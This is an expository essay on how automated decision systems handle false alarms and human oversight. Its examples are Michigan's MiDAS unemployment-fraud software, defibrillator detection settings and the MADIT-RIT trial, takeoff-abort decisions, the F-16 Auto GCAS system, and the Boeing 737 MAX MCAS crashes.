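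Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. Until August 2015, it could accuse a benefit claimant of fraud, decide the case, set a penalty and start collecting the money without any action by staff. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described this process in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* (2020) and called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The system used "logic trees", chains of handwritten if-then rules that the agency had supplied.

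A case typically began when an employer's records did not match a claimant's. In an earlier opinion, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explained that some mismatches were false because MiDAS spread a person's total income for a quarter evenly over the weeks, even if the person had truthfully reported earning nothing in some of them. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other eight. MiDAS would count this as $500 a week for the whole quarter, so the claimant seemed to have hidden eight weeks of wages. Khadija Cole, who later sued, received a notice stating that she had earned $733.45 in every week from early April to late June 2014.

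MiDAS then sent claimants a questionnaire. They had 10 days to answer if they had chosen electronic messages, or 14 days if it came on paper. If they did not answer in time, the logic tree produced a finding that they had intentionally misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers triggered the same finding, even when the claimant indicated that any false information was unintentional. The software had no way to determine intent, which is what separates fraud from a mistake.

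After the finding, MiDAS billed claimants for the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. They had 30 days to appeal. If they neither appealed nor paid, the system intercepted their tax refunds, and the agency could then take money from their wages.

The weakest step was treating silence as proof of intent. Some dishonest people ignore questionnaires, but so do honest people who have moved house, or who have found work and stopped checking their benefits account. If, hypothetically, 70% of dishonest claimants and 60% of honest ones failed to reply, silence would raise the odds of fraud by less than 20%. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped drawing benefits in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014, and she did not reply. A year later the agency charged her $34,475, including $28,380 in penalties.

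A penalty of that size makes a false positive very costly to the person accused, so a finding of fraud calls for strong evidence. The agency's staff seem to have understood this. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting company that helped to plan MiDAS, reported that staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the result too punitive, and it recommended reversing that culture. CSG also recommended that an examiner review each decision the software proposed, but the agency did not adopt this for its automated findings. Even under CSG's plan, an examiner who disagreed with the software would have needed a manager's approval, so agreeing would have been easier.

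Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and former director of the agency who worked on its policies, testified that he had advised against the fraud-finding trees and that his advice "went unheeded", according to a later ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

### Error rates with and without staff

The 93% error rate that most people quote for MiDAS comes from a partial review, which Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) summarised. Of the 53,633 cases MiDAS had flagged, the state had rechecked 22,427 and found no fraud in 20,965.

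The final review covered more cases and gave a lower figure. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (State of Michigan, 2017) reports the results, which cover people who received a fraud penalty and did not appeal.

| | Computer alone | Computer, then an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
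| Findings reversed, approximately | 34,200 | 9,900 |

According to the state, most people whose fraud findings were reversed had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to cheat. Michigan Public's *State refund for unemployment insurance debacle "a drop in the bucket"* (2017) described the accusations in some 44,000 cases as completely false, which is right about the fraud, though many of these people had still been overpaid.

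The 85% is the share of accusations that failed on review, not a false-positive rate, which would also require the number of honest claimants whom MiDAS checked and left alone. The state did not count the frauds that the system missed either. Without a similar review of the years before MiDAS, nobody can tell from these figures how much worse the software was than the staff it replaced.

The share of false accusations was half as large when an investigator was involved, but those cases may have differed from the start, so the investigator's true effect could be larger or smaller. And 44% is still a terrible error rate for findings that a person had handled. Much of the error arose because the agency averaged wages over the quarter. The State of Michigan's interim release *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gave this as the reason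 for 72% of the first 6,872 reversals among cases with staff involvement.

The staff had been working with the same faulty evidence as the software, and the federal court noted that they could also make fraud findings from the same logic trees. A human reviewer could have caught these errors by asking the employer for weekly wages, which are independent evidence, but not by following the tree again. In the 2017 review, staff reversed the averaging cases unless an employer supplied a weekly breakdown. Another 15% of the reversals came from contacting the claimant and learning something new.

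### One rule, thousands of errors

The bail study and MiDAS differ in how errors in separate cases are related. If many examiners decide 40,000 cases, with an independent 5% chance of error in each, they will make about 2,000 errors, and almost certainly between 1,850 and 2,150. If one rule decides all the cases, with a 5% chance that it is wrong in every case and a 95% chance that it is right in every case, the expected number of errors is still 2,000, but the actual number will be either zero or 40,000.

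In practice, examiners' errors are partly connected because they share training and manuals, and even a bad rule gets some cases right. But formulas can outperform people on average, as in Grove's review, while a few formulas fail on a huge scale. Britain's Post Office similarly relied on flawed software, and hundreds of postmasters were convicted of theft or fraud over about twenty years.

One advantage of a shared rule is that a single correction stops the error everywhere. Michigan turned off its automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and reviewers could later trace thousands of reversed findings to wage averaging. Mistakes made separately by a hundred examiners would have been much harder to find.

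MiDAS's mistakes were easy to find. If 85% of the automated findings were wrong, a clerk who rechecked 20 at random would have found 17 errors on average, without the millions of trials needed to test an alarm for a rare catastrophe. Yet the system ran for 22 months, and unappealed findings made by the computer alone averaged about 1,800 a month. Sharon Moffet-Massey, the agency's director, said she had it switched off after staff told her it was finding fraud too often.

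The agency also had little financial reason to check. Its penalty and interest fund had grown from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to SBAM, the state's small-business association. An institution can count its errors when decisions are routine, but it has to give someone that job and the power to stop the system.

### What appeals and refunds repaired

Appeals should have caught the mistakes but mostly did not. They resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the period, about 7% of the total, and the other 62,784 findings were not appealed. Many claimants learned of the accusation only after the 30-day appeal deadline had passed, and the notices did not tell them that they could appeal late for a good reason. Those who did appeal faced a backlog of unemployment appeals of all kinds, which had begun to grow before MiDAS started and peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015,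 as FOX 17 (2016) reported from a state audit.

After the 2017 review, the state began refunding $20.8 million. The month before, it had dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to WXYZ, a Detroit television station. Many of the people it cleared were owed nothing because the agency had never managed to collect from them. In the interim results for cases with staff involvement, only 13% of reversals led to a refund. Jennifer Lord, a lawyer for the claimants, told Michigan Public that the refunds came nowhere near compensating people. A refund does not undo a bankruptcy or months without wages. WDET's *Hundreds Still Awaiting Vindication After Being Accused of Unemployment Fraud* (2017) reported that some people who had never received a notice were still fighting the agency to reopen their cases.

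Two lawsuits tested who would be held responsible for the rest. Four plaintiffs remained when the federal case, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, reached the appeals court. Chief Judge Sutton (2023) ruled for two agency supervisors because those plaintiffs had not shown that the procedures in their cases violated clearly established law.

The other lawsuit, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, began in the state courts in 2015 and ended in a $20 million settlement, which the State of Michigan (2022) announced after the Michigan Supreme Court allowed the plaintiffs to seek damages. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS went live. Bridge Michigan (2024) reported that about 3,200 people would share the money and that, according to their lawyer, each would get back more than they had lost, with extra for those who had suffered a traumatic event. The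 average share works out at $6,250 before legal fees. Tens of thousands of other people had faced the same automated accusations. Because of an earlier ruling, the settlement excluded anyone whose money the state first took before 9 March 2015.

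## Implanted defibrillators: a life-or-death decision left to a machine

In ventricular fibrillation, the heart's lower chambers quiver instead of pumping, and blood stops reaching the brain. The person usually loses consciousness within seconds and dies within minutes, whereas Michigan gave benefit claimants at least ten days to answer its questionnaire. An electric shock can restore a normal beat. An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator, or ICD, delivers that shock from inside the chest without anyone's approval, and doctors read its records afterwards. That puts it at level 7 or above on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

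Doctors still decide in advance who receives an ICD and which heart rhythms it will treat. Most recipients are primary prevention patients, who have a weak heart but have never had a dangerous rhythm. They made up 80% of the 237,627 patients in a study described in the American College of Cardiology's *How Many ICD Patients Receive Appropriate Shock Therapy By 10 Years?* (2025). According to *Incidence and risk factors for first and recurrent ICD shock therapy* (2025), one recipient in eight had an appropriate shock, meaning one for a real ventricular rhythm, within two to seven years. A heart beats about 100,000 times a day, so ICDs monitor roughly a billion heartbeats for each patient who receives such a shock.

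### How an ICD recognises a dangerous rhythm

An ICD senses the heart's electrical signals through a wire, called a lead, and measures the time between beats. Doctors set a heart-rate cut-off and how long the rate must stay above it before the device starts treatment. *A Cumulative Electrical Risk Score Is Associated with Appropriate ICD Therapy*, a hospital study from September 2026, gives a typical example. The device starts treatment when 30 of the last 40 intervals are shorter than 300 milliseconds, which means a rate above 200 beats a minute for about nine seconds. Above 250 beats a minute, where fibrillation is more likely, it needs only eight intervals, or about two seconds. Between 170 and 200, it only records the rhythm.

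Exercise can also produce a fast heartbeat, as can a disturbance in the atria, the heart's upper chambers. ICDs therefore run further tests to tell these rhythms from ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the ventricles and can turn into fibrillation:

- **Onset.** Exercise speeds up the heart gradually, while ventricular tachycardia usually starts abruptly.
- **Regularity.** Atrial fibrillation, a common and less dangerous disorder, makes the ventricles beat irregularly. This test becomes unreliable above about 170 beats a minute.
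- **Upper and lower chambers.** If the ventricles are beating faster than the atria, the rhythm almost certainly started in the ventricles. This is the case in more than 80% of ventricular tachycardias, but the test usually needs a second lead.
- **Shape.** The device compares the electrical trace of each beat with a stored trace of the patient's normal heartbeat.

Doctors usually switch these tests off for the fastest rhythms, because mistaking a lethal rhythm for a harmless one would then be worse than giving an unneeded shock.

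For many tachycardias, the device first tries antitachycardia pacing, a burst of small, usually painless pulses slightly faster than the heart is beating. If that fails, or if the rhythm is very fast, it charges a capacitor and delivers a shock.

### What each mistake costs

If an implanted defibrillator misses a dangerous heart rhythm, the patient can die. But an unneeded shock is painful and frightening, and can itself set off a dangerous rhythm. In the MADIT-II trial, patients who received an inappropriate shock had twice the risk of death, according to *New Diseases Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices (CIEDs)*, though their underlying heart disease may explain some of the difference. The distress from a shock may not last. *Device-related events do not alter long-term psychological distress after implantable cardioverter-defibrillator implantation*, a 2026 study, followed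 patients for two years and reached the conclusion in its title.

Because death is much worse than a needless shock, the action threshold is low, and for about two decades doctors programmed ICDs to respond as fast as possible. The first recipients had all survived a cardiac arrest, so a fast rhythm in one of them was quite likely to be lethal. Early devices also didn't store recordings of the heartbeat, so doctors couldn't see how many shocks were unnecessary.

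Setting the device to wait does not mean leaving the patient untreated, however. If the rhythm continues, the shock still comes, only a few seconds later. Let s be the share of detected episodes that would stop or prove harmless during the extra wait, F the harm of treating one of those needlessly, and D the extra harm of treating a real emergency late. Waiting does less harm on average when:

s × F > (1 − s) × D

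The comparison no longer includes the harm of a missed episode, only the harm of treating late, D, which is usually far smaller. A longer wait makes fainting more likely and can make fibrillation harder to stop, but a ten-second delay rarely determines whether the patient survives. If late treatment does a quarter as much harm as needless treatment, waiting is better whenever more than one episode in five would resolve without help. Nobody could know the true share without trying longer waits on patients.

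### The MADIT-RIT trial

Arthur Moss and colleagues published the main test of waiting in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2012. Their trial, MADIT-RIT, enrolled 1,500 primary prevention patients at 98 hospitals in North America, Europe, Israel and Japan, as Healio's *MADIT-RIT* (2012) reported. The researchers randomly assigned each patient to one of three ways of programming the ICD and followed them for an average of 1.4 years. Boston Scientific, which makes ICDs, paid for the trial.

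Devices with conventional programming treated any rhythm above 170 beats a minute almost at once. Devices in the high-rate group did not treat rhythms below 200, while those in the delayed group treated the same rates as conventional programming but waited longer. Inappropriate treatment means pacing or a shock for something other than a dangerous ventricular rhythm.

| | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
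|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 514 | 500 | 486 |
| Delay at 170–199 beats a minute | 2.5 seconds | no treatment | 60 seconds |
| Delay at 200–249 | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Delay at 250 or more | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Patients treated inappropriately | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) | | 0.21 (0.13–0.34) | 0.24 (0.15–0.40) |
| Patients treated appropriately | 22% | 9% | 6% |
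| Deaths | 34 (6.6%) | 16 (3.2%) | 21 (4.3%) |
| Hazard ratio for death (95% confidence interval) | | 0.45 (0.24–0.85) | 0.56 (0.30–1.02) |

A hazard ratio compares how quickly events happen in two groups, here each new setting against the conventional one. A ratio of 0.21 means first inappropriate treatments happened at about a fifth of the conventional rate. Both new settings clearly reduced inappropriate treatment, but only the high-rate setting had a statistically significant effect on deaths (P = 0.01). The confidence interval for deaths in the delayed group just includes 1, which would mean no difference (P = 0.06). The high-rate and delayed groups differed by only five deaths, so these results don't show that ignoring slower rhythms saves lives and waiting doesn't.

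Appropriate treatments also fell by more than half, but deaths did not rise in either group, as they would have if each treatment had saved a life. Many of the tachycardias that conventional devices treated would evidently have stopped by themselves. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?*, a review from October 2026, points out that ending a ventricular rhythm does not show that the patient would otherwise have died. In terms of the action threshold, the device identified the rhythm correctly, but treating it often prevented no harm. An ICD can therefore be very accurate at identifying rhythms and still treat far too often.

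### Why fewer patients died

Moss attributed the fall in deaths to less pacing and fewer inappropriate shocks. The reduction in shocks can't account for it alone, because about 4% of the conventional group and 2% of the high-rate group received an inappropriate shock, a difference of roughly ten patients, while the conventional group had 18 more deaths. Most inappropriate treatment was pacing, and the American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial* (2012) raised the question of whether pacing itself could be harmful, describing the results as hypothesis-generating.

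Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues (2014), in *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT*, reanalysed the trial's 71 deaths. Patients who had received inappropriate treatment were 2.6 times as likely to die (interval 1.28–5.31). Those who had received only appropriate pacing had no detectable extra risk, although the interval of 0.36 to 2.88 is wide enough to allow a large effect in either direction. After adjusting for the treatments each patient had received, the risk of death was still twice as high with conventional programming as with high-rate programming (1.06–3.71). If fewer treatments fully explained the lower mortality with high-rate programming, that gap should have mostly disappeared.

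Patients who receive shocks may die more often because the shock itself does harm, or because a sick heart causes both the shock and the death. Shocks set off by electrical noise help to separate these explanations because they reach hearts that are beating normally. A 2013 study summarised by Stanford Health Care found that patients whose first shock came from noise or a similar sensing error died at about the same rate as patients with no shock (hazard ratio 0.91). Those shocked for ventricular rhythms or atrial fibrillation did worse. The American College of Cardiology's *Survival After ICD Shocks* (2021) describes a similar pattern in 5,516 patients from five trials, with higher mortality after treatment for fast ventricular rhythms. The Hospitalist reports that further shocks after a first appropriate shock did not increase the risk of death. These findings suggest that a shock is mostly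 a sign of serious heart disease and does less damage than doctors had feared.

A later trial, APPRAISE ATP, gave some patients one burst of pacing before any shock and others only shocks, with modern, slower detection in both groups. The American College of Cardiology's *Assessment of Primary Prevention Patients Receiving an ICD* (2024) reported that pacing delayed the first shock but did not reduce the total number of shocks. Healio (2024) noted more clusters of dangerous rhythms and more deaths in the pacing group, although the difference in deaths could have been due to chance.

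It is still unclear why deaths halved in MADIT-RIT, and the true benefit is probably smaller. Another trial of slower detection, PROVIDE, found a 30% reduction in deaths (confidence interval 2–50%), while a third, ADVANCE III, found no significant difference. Even if waiting left the death rate unchanged, the large drop in unnecessary treatments would be enough to justify it.

### Current settings and error rates

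In an editorial accompanying the trial, Bruce Wilkoff, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, urged doctors to adopt the principle of "waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy". He accepted that devices would then miss some important rhythms. Candace Stuart's *AHA*, a news report from the American Heart Association's meeting, quoted the editorial.

Four heart-rhythm societies turned this into formal advice in 2015. The device should wait until a fast rhythm has lasted 6 to 12 seconds, or 30 beats, before treating it. For primary prevention, the lowest rate treated should be between 185 and 200 beats a minute. The tests for harmless rhythms should stay on at rates above 200, and possibly up to 230. *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement* (Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues, 2020) revised the detailed settings for each manufacturer after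 reports of patients harmed under the first version.

Hospitals still use this advice as their standard. In *Impact of Statement-Concordant Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Programming on Therapy Reduction*, Koya, Temma and colleagues (2025) compared 63 patients in Japan whose devices followed the advice with 63 similar patients whose devices did not. In the first group, 11% received any treatment from their device, compared with 33% in the second. Inappropriate shocks were too rare to compare, with three patients in the first group and two in the second. The patients with the recommended settings were also treated more recently and may have had better drugs. One device failed to treat a tachycardia because medication had slowed the heart rhythm to below the device's cut-off.

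Recent rates of inappropriate shocks depend on the type of device. For ICDs in general, *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* (2023) reports a rate of 7% of patients over four years with modern programming. In MADIT-II, whose patients had older devices, the rate was 13% over two years, according to *Long-Term Complications Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices*. The 2026 study of psychological distress found inappropriate treatment of any kind in 8% of patients over two years.

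Newer devices that keep the lead outside the heart and veins give more inappropriate shocks, partly because they can count signals from the atria as extra beats. *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year* (September 2026) reports inappropriate shocks in 7.1% of patients in the first year, and cites rates of 6.7% to 8.7% for devices with a lead under the skin. Children also have more inappropriate shocks, partly because their hearts beat very fast during exercise. In *Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillators in Children* (2026), 22% of patients had at least one over the 14 years studied, but the number fell rapidly after doctors raised the cut-offs and lengthened the detection time in 2013 and 2014, and the devices continued to catch life-threatening rhythms.

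### What made it possible to learn to wait

No person could have checked these alarms in time, so doctors reduced false positives by programming the defibrillator to require a faster or longer-lasting rhythm before treating it. Ventricular fibrillation rarely stops by itself, while many other fast rhythms do, so waiting another ten seconds can distinguish them without an additional sensor or human review.

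Some patients could take part in the decision, since many remain conscious during a tachycardia. *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* proposes letting them confirm or stop treatment through a phone app. Such a device would have to treat silence as consent, because a patient who has collapsed can't answer. Michigan's software made a similar inference from unanswered questionnaires, but an unanswered urgent alarm on a patient's own phone is much better evidence of an emergency, unless the patient is asleep or away from the phone.

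Doctors could find the right settings because the errors were common and the devices recorded them. In MADIT-RIT, about 100 patients in the conventional group received inappropriate treatment, compared with about 20 in the high-rate group, so the difference was clear without the rule of three. The records that the American College of Cardiology described in 2025 cover about a million patient-years, and three experts reviewed a random sample of 595 episodes from them.

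Stiles and colleagues observe that patients who avoid an unnecessary shock never know it, while doctors document in detail every case in which an ICD fails to treat a lethal rhythm. Someone who judged the settings by case reports would keep making devices more sensitive. Stiles and colleagues therefore give more weight to randomised trials and large registries, which count both kinds of error.

Each mistake also harmed only one patient. A manufacturing fault can affect thousands of ICDs, and companies have had to recall faulty leads, but one device's false alarm does not cause another device to fire. Moss and colleagues could therefore give 986 people slower or less sensitive settings before anyone knew whether those settings were safe. If the settings had proved dangerous, they could have stopped the trial after a limited number of deaths and reprogrammed the surviving patients' devices.

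## Aircraft: aborted takeoffs, ground-collision avoidance and the 737 MAX

Waiting a few more seconds helps a defibrillator distinguish a dangerous heart rhythm from a harmless one. But a pilot who gets an engine warning late in the takeoff run can't wait, because the aircraft is using up the runway it would need to stop. At 140 knots, a typical speed for a large jet at that point, it covers 72 metres a second.

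### Stopping or continuing a takeoff

Before takeoff, the crew calculate a decision speed called V1, which depends on the aircraft's weight, the runway length and the conditions. If an engine fails below V1, the pilot should abort the takeoff. From V1 onwards, the pilot should continue the takeoff and then make an emergency landing. V1 is roughly the highest speed at which the pilot can start braking and still stop on the runway. It is also the lowest speed at which the aircraft can lose an engine and still climb to 35 feet by the end of the runway.

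Wrongly aborting or continuing a takeoff can be fatal. An aircraft that aborts too late runs off the end of the runway, and one that continues with a failed engine at too low a speed may not climb in time to clear obstacles. As Inagaki explains, the crew have only one or two seconds to notice the warning, work out what has happened, decide and pull back the throttles. A burst tyre or a bird strike can produce symptoms similar to those of an engine failure.

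Pilots abort about one takeoff in 3,000, and one abort in 1,000 ends in an overrun, according to a paper by Inagaki in *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (Scerbo and Mouloua, 1998). That makes one overrun in about three million takeoffs. In 58% of the overruns, the pilot had aborted above V1. Crews could have avoided 80% of the accidents by continuing the takeoff or by braking correctly. These figures cover only aborted takeoffs, so they don't show how often crews wrongly continued.

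Aircraft designers already withhold some alarms from pilots during takeoff. If an engine catches fire, the fire bell may stay silent until the aircraft has climbed to about 400 feet, or until about 25 seconds after V1. An earlier alarm might startle the pilot into aborting too late.

### Inagaki's model of who should decide

Toshiyuki Inagaki, a systems engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, used a probability model to ask whether a computer should make this decision. The model starts when an engine-failure warning goes off, and compares the expected cost of letting the computer decide with the expected cost of letting the pilot decide. It makes five assumptions:

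- The warning may be false.
- The pilot takes time to notice the warning, analyse it and act.
- The pilot may mistake a true warning for a false one, or the reverse.
- The pilot may be unable to tell. A "trustful" pilot then assumes that the engine has failed, while a "distrustful" pilot assumes that it is working.
- A wrong or late response has a cost that depends on the situation, including the aircraft's speed.

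The best decider changes as the aircraft accelerates.

| When the warning comes | Who can start to stop by V1 | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | Pilot and computer | Pilot |
| Below V1 but near it | Computer, and the pilot if not delayed | Depends on the situation |
| Just before V1 | Computer only | Depends on the situation |
| Almost exactly at V1 | Neither | Computer, which always continues |

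Far below V1, the pilot has time to recognise a false warning, whereas a computer that acts on every warning will stop needlessly. Almost exactly at V1, it is too late to stop whether or not the engine has failed. A computer can make the right choice from the aircraft's speed alone, but a pilot who knows that the engine failed "before V1" may still try to abort. Inagaki's computer never aborts a takeoff at this point. He thought no pilot would accept a machine that braked while the pilot was trying to take off.

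Between those extremes, either the computer or the pilot can be the better decider. Suppose, as a simplified example, that the computer still has time to stop the aircraft after a warning but the pilot doesn't. Using invented numbers, count a needless but safe stop as 1 unit of harm, taking off with a failed engine as 2, and an overrun as 1,000. If half of all warnings are true and the pilot mistakenly aborts and overruns the runway once in 1,000 warnings, the expected harm per warning is 0.5 for the computer, which stops every time, and about 2 for the pilot. If only a tenth of warnings are true and the pilot makes that mistake once in 10,000, the expected harm rises to 0.9 for the computer and falls to about 0.3 for the pilot.

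In every phase, pilots who distrust alarms do better than those who trust them. Pilots call this attitude being "go-minded", which means requiring strong evidence before aborting a takeoff.

Inagaki concluded that neither the pilot nor the computer should always have authority over the decision, and that authority should pass between them as the situation changes. This conclusion comes from a mathematical model and depends on its assumptions. In the model, the pilot has an advantage at low speed because pilots can recognise some false warnings, but a computer that could check a warning against other engine instruments might recognise them too.

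### Why a better display was not enough

Part of the difficulty is the wording of the warning. "Engine failure" means the pilot should stop if it appears before V1 and go if it appears afterwards, so the pilot has to interpret it under extreme time pressure. Inagaki proposed a display that shows "Go" or "Abort" instead. In his model, this makes the pilot as good as the computer when the warning comes almost exactly at V1. The display can't fully solve the problem when the warning comes just before V1, because only the computer can react fast enough to stop.

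*Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation* (Inagaki, Takae and Moray, 1999) reports an experiment in which a "Go" or "Abort" message worked better than the usual engine-failure caution. However, Inagaki reports that decisions were more accurate when authority could pass between the person and the computer than when only the displays were improved. An instruction to abort can also be correct when it appears but wrong a second later. The researchers called this "time-fragility" and proposed a display to show it.

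NLR, the Dutch aerospace laboratory, tested a related display that continuously predicts whether the aircraft can still stop and whether it could take off safely if an engine failed at V1. FlightGlobal reported that participants in early simulator tests preferred this display to simpler versions and performed best with it.

Inagaki also tested shared authority in a simulated heating plant, which 30 computer science students operated while pipes leaked or broke. The plant's warnings were correct 100%, 90% or 70% of the time. Far more accidents happened when the computer could only advise than when it could send a repair crew or shut down the plant by itself. But less reliable warnings led to more needless shutdowns, and Inagaki concluded that people should stay in control to prevent these shutdowns. Experienced operators might have had fewer accidents than the students did.

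### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Hard turns can make them faint, and in cloud or darkness they can lose track of which way is up. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, so Lockheed Martin, the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes over the controls. It entered service on US Air Force F-16s in 2014.

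According to Air Force Reserve Command, the system continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a terrain profile built from elevation data stored on board. When the predicted path touches the profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. The pilot gets control back once the aircraft is clear of the ground.

Auto GCAS waits until the last moment because fighter pilots often fly low or dive on purpose, and an early recovery would interrupt them. Waiting also makes it clearer whether the pilot needs help. Ten seconds before impact, a healthy pilot may have good reasons not to have pulled up yet, but a pilot who still has not pulled up in the last second or two has probably fainted, become disoriented or failed to notice the ground.

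To decide how long the system should wait, engineers asked test pilots to fly towards terrain in different conditions and pull up when they reached their comfort limit. The pilots also rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015, *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*). The engineers used these flights to work out when an automatic recovery would stop being a nuisance. The "nuisance budget" is the time between that point and the last moment at which the hardest possible recovery would just clear the ground. Earlier systems had used height above the ground, but a limit based on time suited different aircraft equally well.

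Auto GCAS's designers ranked preventing collisions last among their goals, according to NASA briefing slides from 2009. The first goal was to "do no harm", meaning that the system should act only if it is reasonably certain not to make things worse, and the second was not to impede the pilot's mission. This order can make sense even though a needless pull-up usually does much less harm than a crash, because pilots can switch the system off, and too many needless activations would encourage them to do so. If a system could prevent 98% of these crashes but pilots switched it off for half of their flights, it would prevent only about 49%. A less sensitive system that prevented 90% and always stayed on would save many more lives.

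Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, whose most important reason for trusting the system was that it avoided false alarms. The pilots also liked that it pulls up the way they were trained to. Two arrow-shaped marks on the display move toward each other as a recovery approaches, so it doesn't surprise the pilot. Ordinary squadron pilots might see the system differently.

Pilots can also override a recovery. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) lists allowing the pilot to intervene as part of doing no harm, along with not injuring the pilot, damaging the aircraft or making it uncontrollable. But a disoriented pilot may feel sure that a correct recovery is wrong and override it. NLR notes that the early test team let pilots override the system at all times because they insisted on having final authority, but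 that extensive testing and talks with other test pilots changed that attitude. The override on today's F-16s is therefore a compromise between the risks of a faulty recovery and a confused pilot.

By the latest count, the system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Tal Galaor, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, gave these figures at a conference, as NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported on 2 December. The company's website has the same numbers beside its plans for 2019 and 2020, so they may leave out more recent cases. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an undated count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Israel is about to install the system on its F-16s, and the US Navy will begin fitting it to two types of jet, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy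 Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

A count of rescues leaves out any crashes that happen because pilots take more risks when they expect the system to save them. Lyons and colleagues raise this possibility, and a driving experiment shows how quickly people can come to rely on a machine. In *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, Inagaki (2005) describes 20 students using a cruise control that could not brake hard enough for emergencies. For seven trials in a row, it correctly alerted them when they needed to brake themselves. When the alert failed to appear in the next trial, they reacted significantly later.

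### How one faulty sensor brought down two airliners

The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic system that acted on much weaker evidence. The aircraft's large engine housings made it too easy to pull the nose up further when close to a stall, the point at which the wings stop producing additional lift. That handling did not meet the rules of the FAA, the US aviation regulator, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* describes the aircraft as perfectly flyable near a stall by a pilot who knows about this handling. A missed activation would therefore usually have done little harm.

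MCAS relied on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but the original software used only one per flight. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, and forced the nose down. The pilot could interrupt this with a switch on the control column, but MCAS could act again five seconds after the pilot released the switch if the reading was still high. Each activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, and repeated activations could push it so far that pulling back on the column no longer raised the nose.

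Faulty readings set off MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed within minutes of takeoff, killing 346 people in total.

The pilots could have disabled MCAS with two cutout switches, and Boeing had expected them to do this quickly. A different crew had the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft the day before the crash. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they used the switches and landed safely. On Flight 610, the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, then handed over to the first officer, who made weaker corrections and lost control.

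Several things made the problem hard to recognise. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew had no name for what was happening. The standard checklist described a stabiliser that moved continuously, but MCAS moved it intermittently. The faulty sensor also triggered airspeed and altitude alerts and a stall warning that shook the control column. Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to MCAS without simulating those warnings.

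The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* criticises Boeing for rejecting an indicator light for MCAS and for assuming that pilots would respond within four seconds. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic.

After the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for a runaway stabiliser to the flight manual. The Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that air pressure on the tail made the stabiliser extremely hard to move by hand. The crew turned the electric controls back on to raise the nose, and MCAS pushed it down again.

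### What the redesign changed

Aviation authorities grounded the 737 MAX worldwide in March 2019. When the FAA (2020) finished its review, it identified three main problems with MCAS: its use of a single sensor, its repeated commands and how far it could move the stabiliser. Boeing's new software addressed each of them:

- **Sensor comparison.** MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, it stays off for the rest of the flight.
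- **One activation.** MCAS acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, instead of repeating its command while the reading stays high.
- **Limited power.** MCAS cannot move the stabiliser so far that the pilot is unable to raise the nose by pulling on the control column.

Comparing two sensors can reveal that they disagree, but not which one is right. That is enough for MCAS, because it can safely switch itself off. The third change protects against faults that the comparison misses, such as both sensors giving the same wrong reading. Even then, the pilot can keep the aircraft under control before working out what went wrong.

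The redesign also gave pilots more information. AVweb's *737 MAX* reported that an alert for disagreeing sensors would become standard. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) required the new software, new crew procedures and a test of each aircraft's sensors.

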